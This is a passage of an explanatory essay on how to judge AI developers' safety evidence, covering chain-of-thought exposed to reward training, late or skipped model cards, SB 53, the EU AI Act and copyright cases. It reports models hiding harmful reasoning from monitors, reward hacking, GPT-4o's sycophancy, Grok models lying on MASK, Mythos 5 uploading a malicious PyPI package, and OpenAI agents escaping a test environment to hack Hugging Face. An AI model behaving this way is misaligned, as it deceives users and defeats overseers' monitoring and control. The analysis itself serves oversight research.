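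Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are a better pair to compare, because far fewer training episodes exposed Opus 4.8's reasoning to the reward signal. According to a comment on the Redwood post, which cites Opus 4.8's system card, the reduction made no significant difference on SHADE-Arena or on a set of tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning. This is mildly reassuring, but a habit of keeping harmful content out of reasoning could pass from one model to the next. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from older models. Those models had learned from still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If Opus 4.8 learned in the same way, it could have inherited the habit even though its own training did little to teach it.

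Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's models write out noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them, but he doubts that these accidents are the main reason. He guesses that training the models to give better answers also changes their reasoning, because they don't separate the two sharply and sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself. If he is right, removing the bug will not make the reasoning much more open.

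How much the error matters depends on what the developer wants the chain of thought to prove. Anthropic says in its report that it has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete account of how it reasons. It claims only that when a task takes many steps that build on one another, a model probably can't make much use of information it leaves out of its reasoning. To check for hidden codes, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematical problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. Redwood also thinks that training on the reasoning mostly changes what a model mentions when it doesn't need to, and does less to improve its silent thinking. The error therefore weakens the evidence against simple misdeeds more than the evidence against elaborate plots. Some misdeeds that worry Anthropic, such as subtly doing poor work on safety research, may be simple enough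 to need little written reasoning.

A later incident shows why investigators need to know whether they can trust a model's reasoning. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. According to Anthropic, its chain of thought repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to "motivated reasoning". If the chain of thought was candid, the model misjudged its situation. But a model that had learned to omit damaging thoughts might have written the same words as an excuse. Nobody has shown that exposing reasoning to the reward signal affected this case, but it happened in at least 2.7% of the model's training episodes, which makes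 it a little harder to be confident that the model was simply mistaken.

### How easily a check would have found the error

Alex Mallen, who wrote the Redwood post, is more concerned with how Anthropic came to repeat the error than with its effect on Mythos Preview. He argues that after finding the first error in Opus 4.6, the company should have changed its procedures so that at least this mistake could not recur. He estimates that someone could have found the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training in a couple of weeks.

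His simplest suggestion is to look at 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring programs received. If a fault affected 8% of episodes, this check would miss it only about 0.02% of the time (0.92^100). It would have been nearly useless for finding the earlier, smaller error.

| Share of episodes affected | Where the figure comes from | Chance that 100 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
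|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (at least) | 94% | about 110 |
| 0.1% | The ceiling Anthropic is aiming for | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | The earlier error in Opus 4.6 (at most) | 1% | about 30,000 |

An AI developer has some advantages over a drug company in checking for faults. Inspecting an episode does not destroy it, and a computer can do the inspection. A developer can also concentrate checks on the part of training where a fault would do the most damage. The small error in Opus 4.6 occurred mostly near the end of training. If all of it had occurred in the last 1% of episodes, up to 1% of those episodes would have been affected, and checking 100 of them would have had up to a 63% chance of finding the error.

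The calculation holds only if the examples are random and the person reading them knows what to look for. Mallen thinks the second condition may not have been met, because some Anthropic staff may not have known that the scoring programs weren't supposed to see the model's reasoning. He suspects that many groups were building environments at once and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this error, though he calls this speculation. A developer also can't draw a representative sample of environments before it has trained a model with them, so this check might have missed the error in the first affected model, but it could have caught it in Mythos Preview, which came later.

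Mallen also describes an automatic test. The developer takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reasoning is influencing it. A commenter added that software companies routinely run tests like this before they release anything. For this one fault, checking the training process is easy and nearly conclusive, whereas even the model's developer is still unsure what the fault did after testing the finished model.

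Anthropic says its errors, which also included mistakes in monitoring, evaluation and security, pose no significant safety risk "for a model at this capability level", but show a standard of rigour that would not be good enough for more capable models. Mallen mostly agrees about the present risk. He also grants that keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority for Anthropic, and that the company probably takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that it relies on more.

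The remaining disagreement is about how much time there is to improve. Mallen expects AI systems to do more of the work of building their successors, with less human attention to each step. That would make it more likely that a reward program with access to a model's reasoning goes unnoticed. Other safety tests can be compromised in similar ways. For example, a developer might penalise every case of cheating that its monitors flag and end up with a model whose cheating the monitors miss. Mallen's inference from a small bug to a company's general habits is the weakest part of his case, and he limits it himself. But the second error came after a warning, which makes the inference stronger than it would be after a single accident.

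### When a developer cites its own methods as good evidence

Anthropic would be inconsistent if it told critics to judge Mythos Preview by its behaviour alone, because Anthropic itself relies on evidence about how its models were built. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) listed "Experience with prior models" and "Training incentives" among the grounds for expecting little danger, and the April update develops both arguments.

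Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have hidden a consistent harmful goal through months of heavy use. Nobody saw warning signs of such a goal, so the company's way of making models probably does not tend to create one, and a new model made in much the same way should be unlikely to have one either. In the earlier formula, a good record among previous models lowers p, the chance of a defect before anyone tests the new model. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it used to, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than previous ones. It also acknowledges that poisoned training data could make a new model an exception.

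The other argument rests on how Anthropic supervised the training. Before training, the company searched its environments for tasks that rewarded cheating, and separately for tasks that might reward seeking power. It found and fixed many problems with cheating but found nothing worrying related to power-seeking. During training, automatic monitors checked the episodes. When Anthropic tested a key part of this system on known examples of reward hacking, it detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. The company concludes that its training process gives "moderately strong" protection. It has not measured how well the search of the environments works, and it knows that some bad environments got through.

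Anthropic also describes how it tried to avoid spoiling its own tests. Public test sets often contain a unique string of characters, called a canary, which Anthropic used to identify them and exclude them from the training data. It also did not build close copies of its alignment tests for use in training. When monitoring reveals a problem, the company writes a simple test that reproduces it, tries out fixes against that test, and takes the training material for the fix from a source separate from both the test and the monitoring. Because the original monitoring is not used to develop the fix, it remains a fair check on whether the fix worked.

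If these precautions count in a model's favour, departures from them must count against it. Where the chain of thought was exposed to the reward signal, Anthropic had broken a rule of the kind that made its other results credible. The company includes the error in its assessment, as consistency requires. It still judges the risk of misleading alignment tests to be low, but that judgement rests mainly on precautions that outsiders cannot verify.

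A developer's favourable account of its methods can also be honestly mistaken, as the PolyPythia records were. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card saying it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. The following spring it reported that the next Opus model's reasoning had been exposed to the reward signal. None of the published figures concern Opus 4.5, and the assurance may well be true. But since Anthropic had overlooked the fault in one model, it could also have overlooked it in Opus 4.5 and still have written the paragraph in good faith.

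Mythos Preview also shows that reassuring evaluations can miss risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the best-aligned model the company had trained, "by essentially all available measures". An early version had passed a 24-hour review before staff began to use it widely on 24 February. Anthropic later admitted that it had not known then how much risk the model posed. Monitors had detected loosely similar cheating during training, but the company could not tell how this would carry over into real work until it watched the model in use.

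### Whether admitting an error should raise or lower trust

Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered by using its models that their reasoning had been exposed to the reward signal. The public knows about the error because the company published it, so an honest developer may look worse than a secretive one.

A company's silence about errors of this type is reassuring only if the company looks for them and has shown that it will publish bad news. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new models have such an error somewhere in their training. One company looks for these errors, finds 90% of them and publishes what it finds, while another never looks. If neither reports an error in its latest model, the chance that the model has one is about 9% (0.05 / 0.55) for the first company and still 50% for the second.

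When the first company does report an error, confidence in that particular model should fall. On this point, its model is now worse than the other company's, which has an even chance of being sound. The buyer at least knows the extent of the fault and where it occurred, and can give less weight to the model's reasoning in those areas. One disclosure can therefore lower trust in a model's chain of thought while raising trust in what its developer publishes. Repeated admissions of similar errors, however candid, still count against the company's competence. In Redwood's post, for example, Mallen thanks Anthropic for its openness, which he says helps with trust, but the title accuses the company of inadequate processes.

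A disclosure also deserves more credit when it hurts the company making it. Anthropic's disclosure concerned its most capable model and gave critics an argument that they went on to use. Google's measurement is more useful scientifically because it includes a comparison, but it came from a run that no customer would ever use, so publishing it did Google less harm.

Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its protective filters. For most of that time, its published assurances were wrong, and readers could not have known.

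A coding mistake gives customers little ground for a moral objection, since it takes nobody's work and deceives nobody, though concealing one would be different. But if buyers punish only the errors they hear about, developers have a reason to stop looking. American drug law deals with this problem by treating a refused inspection as a fault in itself. Inspections of AI training have so far depended largely on the developer's cooperation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of Opus 4.6 using nonpublic evidence that the company chose to share. A reviewer in that position can find mistakes in the company's reasoning but will struggle to find a bug that the company has not noticed. To find the bug that exposed models' reasoning, someone would have had to run the scoring programs on altered transcripts, which takes access to the training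 environments and, by Mallen's estimate, little time.

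## Models released with safety evaluations skipped, shortened or unpublished

Anthropic disclosed its training errors, but when a developer releases a model without any safety report, outsiders have much less information to judge it by. Critics often say that such a company "skipped safety testing". People use that phrase for four different situations.

A developer may skip a safety test entirely. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, states that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not evaluate whether the model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

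The developer may have rushed a test. In July 2024 an anonymous OpenAI employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned a model's launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said, according to *Openai safety concerns agi*. This was one person's account, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. A rushed test can miss faults that are slow to appear. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing.

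A developer may also test a model properly but not publish the results, as Google says it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Or its managers may overrule doubts raised by its own testers, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

A buyer should draw different conclusions from skipped, shortened and unpublished tests. A skipped test can't catch a defect, and a rushed test is less likely to catch one than a thorough test. An unpublished test may have been excellent, but the buyer can't use its results. If someone warned of a problem and was overruled, the warning is itself some evidence of a fault.

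### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It labelled the model "experimental" and called it the company's most capable yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares the release with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the best then available, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

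Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, replied that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". It first said this on 2 April and had still not published the card a week later. It also did not say whether the British or American government's AI institute had examined the model, although Google had given earlier versions of Gemini to the British institute. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

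Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison fits a model released without testing, but Google said it had tested its model before release and was only reporting the results late. If that is true, publishing the model card late did not deprive Google's staff of any evidence, but everyone else had to take the company's word that it had done the tests, without knowing which ones it had run or what it had found.

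A developer can have good reasons to withhold some results, such as details that would help somebody make a weapon. Under the Seoul promises, companies could withhold such details and commercially sensitive information, but should then share them with their own governments. That exception could justify leaving results out of a card, but it doesn't explain why a card with nothing dangerous in it should be published after the model is released.

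### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company saw a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

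OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, and the small number who got the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, although staff had been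 discussing that risk for some time.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for its models included a section against sycophancy. Without such a test, managers had to weigh testers' unease about the update against good scores and happy users. They launched it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

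The user trial was a poor test for flattery. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, and its A/B tests measured similar ratings, so flattery that won approval in training would also win it in the trial. The expert testers' impressions did not have this problem, which was a reason to give them more weight than such vague impressions would usually get.

OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. If testers feel that something is slightly off about most new models, a company that always waits until they are satisfied will release very little. Whether the decision was reasonable depends partly on how often the testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that figure.

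OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress, but would now treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It would let volunteers try some models early and give feedback, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

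### Grok 4 and the results xAI published six weeks later

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a model card. The company did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had run evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

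Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about contested subjects such as Israel and Gaza. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own as an AI, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI changed the model's instructions to prevent this.

xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. By then people had been using a model whose biological knowledge was, by the company's own account, its area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, compared with 22% for human experts. The card reports that xAI had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. On MASK, a set of questions that tempt a model to contradict what it believes, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time.

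In the card, xAI also defends its decision not to test for nuclear and radiological weapons. It argues that a model is less likely to have learned the relevant information because governments restrict it, and that the materials are hard to get. xAI was using provenance evidence, a claim about what the training data probably did not contain, in place of a test. The argument is plausible, but it would be stronger if the company had searched the data for such information.

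A model card published late may also describe a different product from the one first released. xAI changed Grok 4's instructions after the release, and according to the card, such instructions account for much of the model's good behaviour. The card's figures describe the versions customers could use in August, so they are weak evidence of how safe the model was in July.

### What later testing can repair

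When a developer releases a model without published tests, others can often supply the missing evidence. Microsoft ran its own tests before offering Grok 4 through its cloud service. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) describes the model as "less aligned" than others the company had evaluated and sold directly, more likely to produce harmful content, and weaker on tests of safety and of resistance to tricks that get around safeguards. xAI's model card had reported that the model answered no more than 1% of plainly harmful requests, even when testers used such tricks. The two companies ran different tests, perhaps with different instructions to the model, so both may be right, and a customer can learn more from comparing their results than from either set alone.

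If Microsoft's tests were thorough, a customer worried about harmful content would learn little more from knowing that xAI published its model card late. The same would be true if xAI had never published one. When outsiders can test for a fault, customers lack the missing information only until those tests are done.

A missing or unpublished safety evaluation matters even if independent tests follow, because many people may have used the model before the results come out. Sometimes outsiders can't produce results at all. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so outsiders had little time to study it. Outsiders also usually have to test a model with its safeguards on. xAI removed the safeguards to measure Grok 4's knowledge of weapons, and nobody without the model's weights can do this unless the developer helps. Independent tests also have the same limits as other behavioural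 evidence.

### What a lapse says about a developer's other work

Microsoft's tests of Grok 4 could not show how carefully xAI had screened its training data, protected the weights or tested its next model. People who treat a missing safety report as a bad sign are often thinking about such practices.

The strength of a skipped, shortened or unpublished evaluation as evidence of carelessness depends on how much more often careless developers have such lapses than careful ones do. Suppose, for illustration, that careful developers publish safety reports late for 20% of their releases and careless ones for 40%, and that a buyer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either. One late report raises the chance that the company is careless from 50% to 67%. If its first three reports are all late, the chance is 89%. But if three of its first ten are late, the chance is only about 52%,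 because the seven on-time reports almost cancel out the late ones. Critics who list a company's lapses without counting the times it met its commitments can therefore make an ordinary record look bad.

The calculation assumes that lapses are independent, but a single overworked team might cause several. It also assumes that careful companies publish late less often, but in spring 2025 lateness did little to distinguish the leading developers from one another. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after release and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Critics said Meta's report on Llama 4 lacked detail.

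xAI was late with its safety framework as well as its model card. In February 2025 it published a draft made up largely of placeholders, and it finished a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The new framework barred the release of any model that lied on more than half of the MASK questions. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied on 71.9% of them. xAI's reasons, quoted in a hostile LessWrong post titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, were that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that xAI expected people to use it for programming, not as a general assistant.

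Those reasons may be good, though a model that acts by itself on a programmer's computer arguably has more ways to do damage than one that only replies with text. Even if the release was safe, xAI had set itself a precise limit and made an exception a week later. That exception is better evidence than a late report of how the company would treat its next promise, since a report might be late only because staff were busy.

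xAI's record has since improved. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December to say that it complied with a new California law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, describes assessments of weapons-related abilities, cyberattacks and manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and five days later the company corrected several of its results, including those for MASK and self-harm. The corrections show that the original figures contained mistakes, but also that xAI was willing to fix them in public. Buyers who judge the company only by what it did in the summer of 2025 are using old evidence.

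Being good at publishing safety results is also different from being good at testing. Google published its model card late but, by its own account, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. OpenAI had published detailed safety reports on its big launches but still had no launch test for sycophancy. A secretive developer may therefore test well, but a buyer can't tell from outside whether it does.

### A resignation as evidence

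David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its main safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he announced in The Atlantic that he had quit because the company's culture was "broken", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he believed necessary. He thought its habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge had become too dangerous, and that AI needed precautions more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

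OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, pausing training or holding models back when necessary. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) partly supports this, noting that OpenAI had delayed a model's release over safety concerns. But a company can delay one dangerous model and still hurry the rest, so both accounts could be true.

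Robinson's opinion deserves more attention than an outsider's because he watched the tests turn into reports a dozen times. But he mainly criticizes OpenAI's pace and culture, and does not identify a false figure in any of those reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. His essay is a reason to ask harder questions about how long OpenAI's tests take and who can stop a launch, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular model has a defect.

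Employees give up more by resigning than by complaining, which makes resignation a stronger signal. Discussing earlier departures from OpenAI, Lawfare argued that people who consider AI safety the world's most important problem would leave only if they had lost hope in the company, because they give up perhaps their best chance of working on that problem. But safety staff also leave OpenAI's competitors. In one week in February 2026, senior employees left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, several of them with public warnings, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). These departures may be evidence about the industry, but they don't help a buyer choose between its products. Public accounts also overrepresent critics, because employees who are satisfied with their company's care rarely publish essays about it.

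### What California requires

Promises like those Google made in Seoul had no legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, made some of them legal duties. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. When they release a new model, they must at the same time publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

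The law also forbids materially false statements about these risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Publishing a model card three weeks late could now be a violation, but the law does not specify which tests a developer must run or how long they should take. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026), "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

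Johnston's group accuses OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It released GPT-5.6 in July, after a preview in June, and GPT-6 Astra in early September, but its safety reports for both models assigned no tiers.

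OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It told Fortune that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and it had published test results for these models under that framework. They included a rating of "critical", the highest, for Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The omission stands out because in July OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assessed that danger as promised but didn't publish the result, or never did the promised assessment.

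A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for any model with a high cyberattack risk, and that the company had released this one without them. OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. It also said the model had completed its full testing process. A company that writes its own rules can also explain afterwards what they meant. Because a precise promise is easier to break, the law gives the company a reason to promise little and to phrase it vaguely.

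Seth and Sankarapu complain that SB 53 kept the ambitions of SB 1047, a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, but dropped its means of checking whether they were met, including third-party safety assessments. They are right about the assessments but wrong to say that civil penalties were dropped too, since SB 53 includes them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, is more favourable, arguing that the law lets companies with the expertise design their own precautions while producing evidence that officials can check and later laws can use. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi still argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

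California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law as passed, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

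On 16 November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, missed signs that its models had escaped, and admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

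OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. If the figures are right, however, the public had heard of no more than about a third of the incidents, which would be a much better reason than a late report to distrust the company's silence on other matters.

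### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

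A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to assess the same four dangers as OpenAI's framework, to give evaluators enough time and, in many cases, to use independent evaluators. It sends the results to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, notes that OpenAI wrote its framework to explain how its practices align with the code and SB 53. OpenAI may therefore have promised the missing tiers partly to satisfy European regulators, and California's law may make the promise enforceable.

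| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the main duties | Over 10^26 calculations, from developers with revenue above $500 million | Presumed to include any over 10^25 calculations |
| Tests required | Those the developer's own framework promises | Evaluations by up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke misbehaviour |
| Who sees the results | The public, in summary, when the model is released | The AI Office; under the code, the public gets a summary where reducing the risks requires it |
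| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. It can also demand documents, test a model itself and order the developer to withdraw it. The Commission could use these powers to find out whether a company ran its tests properly, even if the public never sees the results. Buyers would learn less, because the AI Act does not require developers to publish a full safety report. It does require all of them to publish a summary of their training data, but that matters more to disputes over copyright.

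Neither California's SB 53 nor the European code would have done much about the flattering version of GPT-4o. Sycophancy is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and it is not clearly one of the four dangers in the European code. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but a tester who merely felt that a model was slightly off would still have to persuade the company's managers.

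## Books, photographs and personal data used without consent

The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, largely to help people whose work or personal details a developer may have used without consent. These people have an obvious reason to object, but it is less clear why a customer who only wants correct answers should object too. A pirated novel contains the same words as a copy from a bookshop, so a model will learn the same things from either.

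Lack of consent therefore can't directly change how a model behaves. It can be evidence about behaviour if it tends to accompany something that does affect behaviour, such as careless data collection. It can also have later consequences, such as a court order to withdraw the product. Whether using the model is wrong is a separate question, which American authorities have treated very differently in copyright and privacy cases.

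### The ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over pirated copies of their books. The company had saved more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). It had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

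Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books and keeping the pirated copies were separate acts, each needing its own justification. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes the ruling at length. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", especially when the copier makes something with a new purpose. Alsup held that training was fair use, comparing the model to a reader who learns from books and then writes something different. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the books, but the authors had not complained of any output that copied their work.

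Alsup held, however, that Anthropic infringed copyright by building its library of pirated books, and that buying a copy later "will not absolve it of liability for the theft". He doubted that a company could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy, even if the company used the file for training immediately and then deleted it. He did not have to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding never to train on them again.

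On this reasoning, Anthropic was at fault for how it obtained and kept the files. A company that had bought every book could lawfully have trained an identical model. The ruling therefore gives customers no reason to expect worse answers from Claude.

The ruling on training remains disputed. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the finding on piracy, but its article *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup "glossed over" the effect on the market for the original works. Alsup had rejected the authors' claim that models would flood the market with competing books, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

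On 29 September 2026 a higher court, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, ruled against a different AI developer. It upheld a judgment that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by using material derived from the case summaries in Westlaw, a legal database, to build a rival search tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for treating the summaries as protected at all. The ruling was the first by an American appeal court on whether AI training can be fair use, but the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Alsup's view of training has not been overturned, but other judges don't have to follow it, and a similar case against Meta is still active, the National Law Review reports.

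### A settlement that left the models alone

Anthropic settled before a trial on damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California confirmed the terms on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic is to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed books, or about $3,000 each before costs. The legal minimum for ordinary infringement is $750 per work, or about $360 million in total. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion. The settlement is roughly 2% of that maximum.

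The settlement's list covers about one book for every 15 pirated files, partly because many files were duplicates and partly because the settlement excluded books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The owners of those unregistered books keep the right to sue but get nothing from this fund. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,127 per claimed work after the judge reduced the lawyers' fees. By default, an author whose publisher still holds the rights receives half of that.

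Two law firms appealed their exclusion from the fees, and in late August a class member appealed over the size of the payments and the excluded books. Payments were still due to start in the week of 23 November, with about 70% of each award in the first instalment, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the official website for claimants.

The settlement covers only past acts and does not license future training, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the authors' law firms. Owners can still sue if a model's output copies their books. Anthropic must also destroy the two pirated libraries covered by the settlement and any copies made from them. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) says the company has 30 days from final judgment or from the end of any duty to preserve evidence,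 and must certify the destruction in writing. Lawsuits by authors who left the settlement continue, so the duty to preserve evidence may delay the destruction for some time.

Anthropic's settlement did not require it to withdraw any model. One objector asked the court to order the deletion of AI models, and the judge replied that the settlement could not provide this. She also cited Anthropic's statement that no part of the two libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, was in the training data of any commercially released language model. If that is true, deleting Claude would not have removed anything learned from those libraries.

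The statement is evidence of provenance, but it comes from a company with a strong interest in the matter. It also doesn't cover unreleased models or Books3, a third pirated collection that Anthropic had downloaded. Alsup's remark that the company had decided not to train on pirated copies "ever again" suggests that it had trained on some before. Both accounts can be true, but the settlement doesn't assure customers that a model has no pirated books in its history.

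### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further in privacy cases. The FTC (2021) alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, let only users in the EU and three American states choose whether to use face recognition. The company allegedly switched it on for everyone else, with no way to turn it off, and kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. Everalbum combined faces from the app with images from public sources to develop face-recognition technology for other businesses, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse*. The settlement required the company to delete the improperly kept photos, the numerical descriptions of faces derived from them, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures.

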